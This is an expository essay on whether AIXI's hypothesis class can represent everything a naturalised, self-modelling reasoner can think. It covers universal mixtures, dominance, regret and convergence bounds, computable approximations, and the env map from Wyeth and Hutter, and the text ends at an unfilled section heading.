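# Can AIXI represent everything a computable agent can think? Hypothesis space, dominance and self-reference

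## AIXI and the claim about what it can represent

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. AIXI starts with no knowledge of the particular world it will face. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more credence to those with shorter programs, revises these credences as it makes observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. It serves instead as a standard for practical systems to approximate. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents it as the first complete theory of artificial intelligence.

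AIXI exchanges signals with the world, but the model places the reasoning behind those signals outside the world, which critics have objected to for years. A real machine reasons with a chip that is part of the world, so the chip can overheat, somebody can reprogram it, or an anvil can fall on it. Critics say AIXI cannot represent such facts about itself, while defenders say it can represent whatever any program can, including these facts. Much of the dispute depends on what "represent" means, but the first question is what AIXI's hypotheses are.

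### The setting

At each step $t$, an agent sends an action $a_t$ to an environment, which returns a percept $e_t$ consisting of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. For a robot, the action might be a motor command, the observation a camera image, and the reward a number that a human supervisor enters. The history before step $t$ is the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every possible history.

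An environment is the other half of the exchange. It is a rule $\nu$ that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

for the probability that the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ come back if the agent performs $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The actions stand to the right of the double bar because the environment takes them as input. It assigns no probability to them and has nothing to predict about what the agent will do. The rule is also "chronological", meaning that a percept may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones.

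Hutter does not require these probabilities to add up to one. With ordinary probabilities, the chances of all the ways a sequence can continue sum to the chance of the sequence so far. A semimeasure may fall short:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;\sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1}).$$

The shortfall is the probability that the sequence stops. For example, if $\nu$ gives probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and zero to the rest after some history and action, the remaining 0.2 is the probability that no further percept arrives. Percepts stop arriving when a simulating program enters an endless loop and prints nothing more.

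Hutter also requires only that the probabilities be lower semicomputable, which is a weaker condition than being computable. A function $f$ is lower semicomputable if some program, given $x$, produces estimates that never decrease and that converge to $f(x)$. Take the probability that a certain machine, fed with coin flips, ever prints the digit 1. A program can try all the short flip sequences for a few steps each, then longer sequences for more steps, and add up the probability of those that have printed a 1. The total rises towards the true value, but a run that is still going might print a 1 later or never, so we can't tell how much is missing. Every computable probability rule is also lower semicomputable, so the weaker condition excludes none of them. Hutter uses it because a program can list the lower semicomputable rules, whereas no program can list exactly those rules that always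 return an answer.

The set of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures is AIXI's hypothesis class, $\mathcal{M}$. What remains is to decide how much credence each member gets at the start. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, in this approximating sense, on some fixed universal machine. (A different machine changes the lengths by at most a constant.) As *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* specifies, the codes are self-delimiting: no code is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ at or below one. The universal mixture is then

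$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;=\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, but no member of the class has weight zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the mixture is itself lower semicomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the construction almost unchanged, with the same class, and presents the Kolmogorov prior as the natural choice.

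AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward under $\xi$. If the agent plans up to a last step $m$, its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

with the history so far held fixed. The formula is easier to read from the right. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come back, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts that will have arrived by then. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent gets to see the result of one action before it chooses the next, much as a chess player plans a reply for each move the opponent might make.

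*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes AIXI from two related agents. AI$\mu$ knows the true environment $\mu$ and acts optimally in it. AI$\xi$ does not know $\mu$ and maximises expected reward under a mixture over some countable class of environments. AIXI is AI$\xi$ with all of $\mathcal{M}$ as its class and $2^{-K(\nu)}$ as its weights.

### One update and one choice

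The full class is out of reach by hand, but the arithmetic is the same for a class of two. Suppose the agent faces two levers, left and right, and each pull pays a reward of 1 or 0. The percept is just the reward. The two candidate environments, with complexities invented for the example, are these:

| Environment | $K$ in bits | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
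| $\alpha$ | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$ | 5 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1 |

$\alpha$ has the shorter program, which makes it four times as credible as $\beta$, so the starting credences are 4/5 and 1/5. The left lever therefore gives a reward with probability $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac14=0.65$ and the right lever with probability $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac15\cdot1=0.60$. With two pulls to plan for, the agent also has to count what it will learn from the first result. The nested sums and maxima give an expected total of 1.3625 for starting on the left and 1.30 for starting on the right, so the agent pulls left.

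Suppose the lever gives a reward of 0. This result had probability 1/4 under $\alpha$ and 3/4 under $\beta$. Multiplying each environment's weight by the probability it assigned to the result yields $\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{4}{128}$ for $\alpha$ and $\tfrac1{32}\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac{3}{128}$ for $\beta$, so the credences are now 4/7 and 3/7. One pull has reduced the odds in favor of $\alpha$, which began ahead because its program is shorter, from 4:1 to 4:3.

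For the second and last pull, the left lever has an expected reward of $\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac37\cdot\tfrac14\approx0.54$ and the right has $\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac37\cdot1\approx0.71$. The agent switches to the right lever, even though it still considers $\alpha$ more likely, because the right lever always pays 1 in $\beta$. If the right lever then paid 0, the probability of $\beta$ would drop to zero and stay there, since that result is impossible in $\beta$.

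AIXI does this with infinitely many environments at once, most of them nothing like levers. For example, a long enough program can simulate a physical universe, with planets and laboratories in it, and send the agent the view from one camera.

### Prediction alone, and prediction with choice

The predictive part of this machinery is older than AIXI. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as a theory of how to continue a sequence, and Solomonoff induction does nothing except predict. Its data are a single string $x$, and its prior, in the form that *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives, is the probability that a universal machine $U$ fed with coin flips prints something that begins with $x$:

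$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$. An equivalent definition takes a weighted mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures on strings, which is the recipe for $\xi$ without the actions. AIXI adds two things. Its hypotheses take actions as input, so that they can answer "what would I see if I did this?", and it uses the answers to choose. Hand the record of the lever game to a Solomonoff inductor as one long string, and it will try to predict the pulls along with the payouts. AIXI's hypotheses predict only the payouts. Much of the informal argument about AIXI moves between the two theories without notice, and the strongest statements of the defence come from discussions of Solomonoff induction.

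### Where the dispute began

In this debate, a Cartesian agent is one whose model places its own reasoning outside the world, connected to it only by actions and percepts. A naturalised agent's model of the world includes the physical process that carries out its reasoning. Hutter himself, writing with Wyeth, calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They also mention the common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. The remaining dispute is whether AIXI loses anything by being Cartesian.

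*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2014, argues that AIXI cannot consider the hypothesis that its own reasoning is a changeable physical process. The post draws on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI whose views need not be Hutter's. Rob argues that AIXI's hypotheses are all about what sends it its percepts, and that more data or computing power would not help because the problem is the form of the hypotheses. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it is not in its own hypothesis class.

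If the thesis is right, the theory of ideal reasoning is incomplete and needs a replacement for Solomonoff induction that starts from the reasoner's place in the physical world. Bensinger calls the project of finding that replacement "naturalised induction". In his sketch, which he describes as informal, the agent would look for simple lawful worlds in which its data are likely to occur, together with "bridge hypotheses" that link events in such a world to the agent's experiences.

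A commenter called Cyan, self-described elsewhere in the thread as a practising Bayesian statistician, stopped reading partway through to object. Bensinger had written that AIXI's hypothesis space lacked the notion of AIXI depending on a material object. Cyan replied that if naturalised induction is a computer program, then the notion "is in AIXI's hypothesis space -- by definition". This objection doesn't depend on how naturalised induction would work. The critics will want a method they can run, and by Cyan's argument any method a computer can run is already among AIXI's hypotheses.

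Bensinger answered that the last part of the post, which Cyan had not yet reached, addressed this worry. There Xia states the defence more boldly than Cyan did, arguing that AIXI's hypothesis class includes every computable possibility and that any naturalised agent will presumably be computable, so "anything your agent can think, AIXI can think too". Xia also says that "In the limit, AIXI always wins against programs", because if naturalised reasoners do predict better, AIXI will come to rely on a naturalised program and simulate it to make its own predictions.

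Yudkowsky later wrote a version of the same defence, again for a fictional character. In *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue on Arbital, a site for explaining mathematics and related subjects, the enthusiast Blaine tells the sceptic Ashley that the mixture of all programs contains an exact copy of the mathematician Terence Tao. When Ashley suspects that human thinking has an ingredient the formalism lacks, Blaine answers that Solomonoff induction "literally incorporates a copy of you thinking about whatever you're thinking right now". She also complains that the formalism cuts the reasoner off from the universe. Blaine replies that if seeing oneself as part of the universe leads to better predictions, programs that reason this way will gain weight quickly.

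Critics wrote the most forceful statements of the view, but Cyan's comment suggests that they did not invent a convenient opponent. Cyan, a working statistician, arrived at the core of Xia's argument before reading Xia's speech, and kept defending it in the thread afterwards.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the statements by Cyan, Xia and Blaine amount to the following argument.

1. A naturalised reasoner, one that treats itself as a physical thing open to damage and rewriting, is a program, or at least a program can do everything it does.
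2. Every program that assigns probabilities to percepts is in the class $\mathcal{M}$, and so has positive weight in $\xi$.
3. AIXI's predictions match, in the limit, those of anything in the class.
4. Therefore AIXI can think whatever a naturalised reasoner can think, and in the long run it loses nothing by being Cartesian.

The first premise rests on the assumption that human brains are computable. Xia argues from this assumption that the mental states brains implement are also computable, and notes that people can think of themselves as mortal bodies. An artificial reasoner that someone intends to build and run satisfies the premise without this assumption.

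The second premise can puzzle a newcomer, because $\mathcal{M}$ is a class of environments and a reasoner does not look like an environment. Arbital closes the gap with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for guessing the next item in a series of ones and zeros. After $k$ ones and $n$ zeros, it gives the next item a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{k+n+2}$$

of being a one. After four ones and one zero, that is 5/7. A person could use the formula as a method of prediction and hold no view at all on what produces the series. Yet the formula also describes a definite world, in which somebody rolls a ball to a random spot on a table, then rolls more balls and writes down a one whenever a ball stops to the left of the first. The two readings assign the same probability to every series, so in the mathematics they are one object. A naturalised reasoner gets into $\mathcal{M}$ by the same route.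 Feed it the history and the latest action, let it work out what it expects to perceive, physical self-model and all, and write down its probabilities. The result is a rule that turns histories and actions into probabilities of percepts, which is what "environment" means here.

The mechanism behind the third premise is the one in the lever example. A program that starts with a weight above zero gains weight relative to its rivals whenever it gives the actual percept a higher probability than they do. A theorem on Solomonoff's mixture limits the total error that can build up during this process, and the limit is higher for longer programs. Blaine relies on that theorem when he claims that the mixture catches up with Tao, and Xia's line about always winning in the limit is an informal version of it.

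Xia concludes that AIXI's infinite list of hypotheses contains a copy of the naturalised reasoner, and also that AIXI will find this copy, if it predicts well, and act on its advice. Bensinger's project would then contribute little as a theory of ideal reasoning. A naturalised design might still need less computation, or learn sooner that anvils are dangerous, but AIXI would eventually know everything that design knew.

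## What the dominance theorem guarantees

Xia's claim that AIXI always wins against programs in the limit rests on dominance, a property of the universal mixture. Dominance has a one-line proof, and two theorems follow from it. The regret bound limits how much worse the mixture can predict, in total, than any computable predictor, wherever the data come from. Under the stronger convergence theorem, the mixture's probabilities approach the true ones, but only if the process that generates the data is in the hypothesis class. People arguing about AIXI often confuse the two results, which makes the defence look stronger in some places and weaker in others than it is.

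### Dominance and the regret bound

It is easiest to start with strings and leave actions out. Take any member $\mu$ of the class and any string $x$. The mixture $\xi(x)$ is a sum with one term for each member, and no term is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for $\mu$ alone:

$$\xi(x)\;=\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

If $\mu$ has a 10-bit program, $\xi$ assigns every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability that $\mu$ assigns it, however long the string is. The same inequality holds for the probability of any percepts given any actions.

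The proof requires only that the weight of $\mu$ be positive, so other positive weights would give the same theorem with different constants. Sterkenburg (2026) therefore argues, in the survey chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, that dominance is what provably makes the mixture a good predictor, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, adds to the explanation.

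To get from dominance to a claim about predictions, we need a way to score them. Log loss charges a predictor $-\log_2 p$ bits when it gave probability $p$ to what then happened. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1/4 costs two, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. The probability of a string is the product of the step-by-step forecasts, so the losses on $x$ add up to $-\log_2\nu(x)$. The regret of $\xi$ against a computable predictor $\nu$, meaning its extra cumulative loss on the same data, is therefore

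$$-\log_2\xi(x)-\bigl(-\log_2\nu(x)\bigr)\;=\;\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;K(\nu).$$

The last step is to take the logarithm of both sides of the dominance inequality. This shows that the log loss of $\xi$ exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most about $K(\nu)$ bits on every sequence, at every length.

We can check the bound on the lever game. Take the credences 4/5 and 1/5 as the weights of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and suppose that the left lever gives reward 0 and the right lever then gives reward 1. Environment $\beta$ assigns these results probabilities 3/4 and 1, for a total loss of 0.415 bits. The mixture assigns them 0.35 and 5/7, which multiply to 1/4, so its loss is exactly 2 bits. Its regret against $\beta$ is 1.585 bits, which is within the bound of $-\log_2\tfrac15\approx2.32$ bits. The mixture's loss is also lower than that of $\alpha$, which is 3 bits.

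The derivation assumes nothing about where $x$ came from, so the source could be a program, a physical process that no program can simulate, or an adversary. Suppose an adversary can somehow calculate $\xi$ and always supplies a bit to which $\xi$ gave probability 1/2 or less. Then $\xi$ loses at least one bit per step, which is no better than tossing a coin. But by the regret bound, every computable predictor $\nu$ loses at least $t-K(\nu)$ bits over the first $t$ steps of that sequence, so in the long run none does noticeably better than a coin either.

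Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the truth on all computable sources, and universally optimal if it does about as well as any available method on any data. He compares optimality to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but that it may be possible to prove that it succeeds whenever any method does. Optimality is attractive because it requires no assumptions about nature. Sterkenburg repeats a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are.

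The regret bound therefore holds even if the physical world is uncomputable, as a world containing AIXI certainly is. If some naturalised program predicts the agent's percepts well, $\xi$ predicts them nearly as well in total, whatever world the agent is in.

### Convergence to the true probabilities

Two predictors can keep disagreeing even when neither has much total regret against the other. Suppose the data alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and one predictor always gives a 1 probability 0.6 while another always gives it 0.4. Their losses over each pair of steps are equal, so neither ever has more than a fraction of a bit of regret against the other, though their probabilities always differ by 0.2. Something similar happens with Solomonoff's mixtures. Two mixtures built on different universal machines dominate each other, so their total losses on every sequence stay within a constant of each other.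 Yet Sterkenburg reports that for each such pair there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Agreement needs a further assumption, that some $\mu$ in the class actually generates the data. Here is how it enters. If $\mu$ generates the data, no forecast has a lower expected log loss than $\mu$'s own, so the expected extra loss of $\xi$ is zero or more at every single step. The regret bound caps the sum of these amounts at $K(\mu)$, however long the sequence runs. Infinitely many non-negative numbers with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, and the expected extra loss can only be close to zero when $\xi$'s probabilities are close to $\mu$'s. For a sequence of bits the result is

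$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Bigl[\bigl(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$ and $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ for the average over the data that $\mu$ might generate. If something else generates the data, the argument breaks at the word "every". The mixture may then lose to $\mu$ at some steps and gain at others without end, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.4.

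This theorem made Solomonoff's approach famous. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states it as a bound on the total mean squared distance between the mixture's probabilities and those of an "informed" predictor that knows the true distribution. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* identifies dominance as the central ingredient of the proof. If the true distribution has a complexity of 1,000 bits, for example, the mixture's forecast can miss the true probability by 0.1 or more at no more than about 34,700 steps on average, out of infinitely many.

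When the source is a program that prints one fixed sequence, the number of wrong guesses $\xi$ makes is at most the program's length in bits. Each time $\xi$ gives the wrong bit the higher probability, the right bit has a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss is at least one bit. The program has no log loss, and by dominance the total for $\xi$ can exceed the program's by at most the program's length. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a slightly looser bound, about 1.4 errors per bit of program, from a more general theorem, and notes that the general bound can be improved. The bound holds even if no person would spot the pattern. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a sequence made up of every 74th digit in the binary expansion of $\pi$.

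Even the informed predictor makes mistakes when the source is random. If it makes $E$ mistakes, the mixture makes at most on the order of $\sqrt{E}$ more, according to *On the Computability of AIXI*. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extends the comparison to any bounded measure of loss. The mixture's total loss is finite if the informed predictor's is, and otherwise the ratio of the two totals approaches one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also shows that the mixture merges strongly with every computable measure, which means that their largest disagreement over all future events, including events that take infinitely long to settle, goes to zero.

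The extra condition is that the class must contain the true distribution. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls this "essential" and adds that a larger class makes it less restrictive. *On the Computability of AIXI* describes it as a rather weak assumption because $\mathcal{M}$ is so large. That seems fair for weather records or stock prices, but the assumption is much harder to justify when the world contains AIXI itself, which no program can simulate.

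The mixture can still converge when the true source is outside the class, although this isn't guaranteed in general. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers a coin whose chance of landing heads is an uncomputable number. No program gives the exact probabilities, but Laplace's rule of succession is in the class, and over $n$ tosses it loses at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits relative to the true bias. The mixture therefore loses at most that amount plus a constant. After a million tosses, the bound is about 20 bits plus the constant, and the average loss per toss goes to zero as the number of tosses grows.

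The informal defence sometimes claims more than the theorem guarantees. In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine claims that Solomonoff induction makes a bounded number of errors relative to any program that reasons as Ashley prefers. This is correct as a claim about total log loss, and it needs no assumption about the world. But the regret bound does not support Blaine's talk of "zeroing in on the Terence Tao hypothesis", because the mixture could match that hypothesis's total loss while putting its weight on quite different programs that predict as well or better. Xia's prediction that AIXI will come to rely on a naturalised program and simulate it has the same weakness, because the theorem guarantees only a prediction score, which AIXI might reach without ever giving much credence to such a program.

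### How large the constant can be

Suppose two predictors compete to forecast the same recurring event, such as a warning light that comes on after the agent's processor overheats. One is a naturalised predictor, whose program models the processor as a physical object and needs 1,000 more bits than its rival. It gives the event a probability of 0.9 each time, where the rival gives 0.6. If the event always occurs, the naturalised predictor gains $\log_2(0.9/0.6)\approx0.585$ bits per step. It starts 1,000 bits behind, so it draws level after about $1{,}000/0.585\approx1{,}710$ steps. In a mixture of just these two, the course of events looks like this:

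| Steps observed | Odds for the naturalised predictor | Mixture's forecast for the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2^{1000}$ to 1 against | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | $2^{415}$ to 1 against | 0.600 |
| 1,700 | 47 to 1 against | 0.606 |
| 1,710 | 1.2 to 1 in favour | 0.765 |
| 1,720 | 70 to 1 in favour | 0.896 |
| 1,730 | about 4,050 to 1 in favour | 0.900 |

For 1,700 steps the mixture forecasts almost exactly as the rival does, and within another 30 it forecasts like the naturalised predictor. By then it has lost nearly all of the 1,000 bits that the bound allows. The table only illustrates the mechanism, because in the full class a short program that gives the event a probability of 1 would probably overtake both predictors. The switch takes longer when the data are less regular. If the event occurs nine times in ten, so that a forecast of 0.9 is exactly right, the naturalised predictor gains only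 0.326 bits per step on average and needs about 3,060 steps. If the two predictors always gave the same forecasts, the odds against the naturalised predictor would stay at $2^{1000}$ to 1 forever, because only a difference in forecasts can change them.

A real reasoner would need far more than 1,000 bits. The dialogue on Arbital puts its copy of Terence Tao in a simulated room, which might take a petabyte to specify. Blaine concludes that the mixture should make no more than "a quadrillion bits of error" relative to Tao. A petabyte is about eight quadrillion bits, so the bound is eight times looser than he says. Such a large bound may still be tolerable if data arrives quickly. If the mixture made one forecast a second and lost one bit to Tao each time, it would take some 250 million years to reach the bound. On high-definition video at 60 frames a second, with a loss of one bit per pixel,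 it would take about two years.

Blaine expects the true figure to be much lower. He may be right, since an upper bound does not rule out faster learning, and a far shorter program might predict as well as Tao does. He suggests a program for a simple universe that runs long enough to produce a vast civilisation. He guesses that a machine with fewer than a thousand states could extract good predictions from it, though he admits that it is not obvious how. None of this is proved, and the guaranteed figure is still the length of the original program.

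The length also depends on the choice of universal machine, and the constant that separates two machines has no general limit. Sterkenburg points out that, for a fixed sequence, we can choose machines that make its complexity differ by as much as we like. Ashley and Blaine consider a perverse machine on which "the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.99" has a tiny program while a fair coin takes two billion bits. On data that are half ones and half zeros, the 0.99 hypothesis loses about two bits per item against the fair coin, so the fair coin outweighs it in the mixture after roughly a billion items, or a little over six months at 60 items a second. Ashley then asks about a machine that needs a googol (10^100) bits for the fair coin. Blaine offers no theorem against this and replies only that choosing such a machine would be visibly foolish.

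### What a bound on the total leaves open

The regret bound limits the total excess log loss over all predictions, but AIXI's critics often worry about a single prediction. If $\xi$ gives probability one in a thousand to an event to which a rival assigns probability one, and the event happens, $\xi$ loses about 10 bits. At one in a million it loses about 20. A bound of 1,000 bits therefore permits fifty one-in-a-million errors, and one may be too many if the event is an anvil falling on the agent's processor. For a given probability, log loss is the same whether the forecast concerns the colour of a pixel or the survival of the machine.

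The bound also leaves open when the losses occur. An environment might follow a familiar rule until step $N$ and then depart from it. For a typical $N$ near a million, its program needs only a few dozen bits more than the program for the rule. $\xi$ can then forecast almost perfectly for a million steps and get step $N$ badly wrong while staying well within the bound. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the limit, and neither its cap on the total error nor the regret bound specifies a step by which the errors must end.

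Both results cover only the data that the agent receives. AIXI compares forecasts for many actions but sees what follows from only the one it takes. If an agent never pulls the right lever, its forecasts for that lever may stay wrong forever without adding to its log loss. This is one reason good prediction need not lead to reward. Similarly, if the percepts stop, no later percept can test the agent's forecasts about what comes afterwards.

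In the table, the naturalised predictor caught up because the overheating happened about 1,700 times and the agent was there to observe it each time. The defence therefore works for damage that is mild and frequent. But a reasoner gains most from treating itself as breakable when the damage is severe and happens only once, and the bound guarantees almost nothing in that case.

### Approximations and universality

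So far the competitor has been the uncomputable $\xi$ itself. People who want to use the theory generally reply that a machine can approximate $\xi$, for instance by running only short programs for a limited time. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continues this work by examining the robustness of learned universal predictors. Do the guarantees also hold for these approximations?

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that proponents' replies to two old objections conflict. The first objection is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Proponents reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, so the choice eventually stops mattering. The second is that the prior is uncomputable, to which they reply that computable approximations exist. But these approximations need not converge with one another, so proponents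 who rely on them can no longer use convergence to answer the first objection.

His argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor $p$, the construction calculates $p$'s forecast for the next bit at each step and writes down a bit to which $p$ gives probability 1/2 or less. Since $p$ is computable, so is the resulting sequence, and a program can print it. Yet $p$ never does better than a coin flip on this sequence and gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence, and different predictors can fail on different sequences.

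The simplest illustration is the predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2 whatever has gone before. Applied to this predictor, with ties resolved in favour of 0, Putnam's recipe produces an endless run of zeros. Another computable predictor may be certain of zeros from the start. On that run, the first predictor always gives the next zero probability 1/2 and the second always gives it probability 1, so shared evidence never brings them closer. Neth adds, using a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, that when two priors differ in this way on what they treat as impossible, at least one must assign positive probability to shared evidence driving them to maximal disagreement. One could require all acceptable approximations to treat the same things as impossible, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

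A defender might answer that the uncomputable prior is the one she really holds, and that the approximations are only tools for working out what it implies. Neth accepts that holding such a prior would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it is unable to compute. That seems right for any machine we might build, because its actual forecasts come from a computable procedure, and its losses depend on those forecasts even if we call them estimates of something better.

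Sterkenburg goes further and concludes that no universal prediction method exists. Putnam's construction shows that no predictor can both learn every computable pattern and be computable. Moving to lower semicomputable semimeasures allows the mixture to belong to its own class, but it doesn't make the forecasts computable. A forecast is a ratio of two of the mixture's values, and although each value can be approximated from below, the ratio is only limit-computable. A user would have to stop the approximation at some point and act on the current guess. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and therefore fails to learn some computable pattern. Without such a rule, the user has no procedure to follow. Proponents may say that Solomonoff's definition is the best available compromise between the two requirements, but Sterkenburg replies that it could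 equally be said to fail both. He also finds little guidance in the advice to approximate the ideal, since any computable method counts as an approximation given a suitable choice of universal machine and cut-offs.

This is consistent with Xia's claim, which compares the ideal AIXI with programs, but it limits what the claim can show about machines that could be built. A computable mixture over a restricted set of programs still dominates the members of that set, by the same one-line proof, so it has a regret bound against a naturalised predictor if the set includes that predictor. This depends on the designer's limits on program length and running time, and the dominance theorem for the full class does not show whether the set includes it.

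## Three senses in which a hypothesis can represent a thought

Xia could mean at least three things by claiming that AIXI can think "my reasoning runs on a chip, and the chip is getting hot". In the predictive sense, AIXI represents this thought if one of its hypotheses gives every percept the same probability as a reasoner who has the thought. In the simulated sense, AIXI represents it if one of its hypotheses is a program that simulates such a reasoner and the hot chip it runs on. The first-person sense is stricter, because AIXI itself must have the thought, and "my reasoning" must refer to AIXI's reasoning, not a simulated reasoner's.

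The regret bound concerns only the predictive sense. Bensinger and his critics mostly agree about the simulated sense, but they disagree about whether lacking the first-person sense leaves AIXI missing anything.

### Turning a joint predictor into an environment

A naturalised reasoner regards its own actions as events in the world, so it has forecasts about them as well as about its percepts. Mathematically it is a probability distribution $\lambda$ over whole histories $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a "universe". The members of $\mathcal{M}$ take actions as input and don't predict them, so $\lambda$ is not yet one of AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter define a map, env, that makes it into one. The map keeps $\lambda$'s forecast of each percept, given the history and the latest action, and multiplies these forecasts together:

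$$\mathrm{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;=\;\prod_{i=1}^{t}\lambda(e_i\mid a_1e_1\dots a_{i-1}e_{i-1}a_i).$$

The forecasts for the possible next percepts add up to at most one, so the result satisfies the condition for a chronological semimeasure. Each factor is the probability of the history up to $e_i$ divided by the probability of the history up to $a_i$. If $\lambda$ is computable and the denominators are never zero, a program can compute these ratios to any precision. The result is then in $\mathcal{M}$, and its program is longer than $\lambda$'s by at most a constant.

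As an example, suppose a robot can answer a visitor or stay silent, after which a warning light may come on. The robot's self-model $\lambda$ gives probability 0.9 to a sound chip, in which case the robot answers 95% of the time and the light comes on 10% of the time. With probability 0.1 the chip is damaged, in which case the robot answers half the time and the light comes on 80% of the time. Given the state of the chip, the answer and the light are independent. The joint probabilities are these:

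| | Light on | Light off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot answers | 0.1255 | 0.7795 | 0.905 |
| Robot stays silent | 0.0445 | 0.0505 | 0.095 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the environment, in which the light comes on with probability 0.14 if the robot answers and 0.47 if it stays silent. The map discards the totals, which are $\lambda$'s forecasts of what the robot will do. A reasoner that expected silence half the time, but had the same forecasts for the light given each action, would map to the same environment. Conversely, Wyeth and Hutter point out that combining a given environment with any action probabilities gives a joint distribution.

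The conversion also changes how a planner interprets the probabilities. In $\lambda$, silence is a symptom of damage, but an agent that plans with env($\lambda$) treats answering as a way to make the light much less likely. If it dislikes the light, it will answer for that reason. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes another conversion, taken from causal decision theory, in which the reasoner updates its beliefs on percepts but not on its own actions. The light then has probability 0.17 whatever the robot does. In this example both environments are computable, so AIXI considers both.

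The condition about zero denominators matters because a reasoner that is certain it will answer gives silence probability zero, so its forecast for what would follow silence is 0/0, which is undefined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires every history to have positive probability, and it notes that a mixture has this property if it includes a universe that behaves completely at random. If we mix $\lambda$ with 0.1% of such a universe, the log loss on the joint record rises by at most 0.0015 bits, however long the record is. But after an action that $\lambda$ had ruled out, every forecast comes from the random universe and so reflects no knowledge of what would follow.

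Wyeth and Hutter caution that env($\lambda$) may be outside $\mathcal{M}$ when $\lambda$ is only lower semicomputable. Its forecasts, like Solomonoff's, are ratios of two values approximated from below, and such a ratio need not rise towards its limit. If the numerator goes from 0.2 to 0.3 while the denominator goes from 0.4 to 0.9, the estimated forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.33. They write that the conversion from $\lambda$ to env($\lambda$) "does not seem" to stay within the lower semicomputable class, and that a clean example of the failure is hard to find. They also conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the environment obtained from Solomonoff's mixture over joint records. If so, that environment is outside $\mathcal{M}$.

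These points weaken Xia's claim only slightly. Any naturalised reasoner that someone could build and run is computable, and a little randomness removes the zero probabilities. The claim is correct in the predictive sense for every such reasoner. The exceptions are idealised reasoners that are themselves uncomputable.

### Copies inside hypotheses

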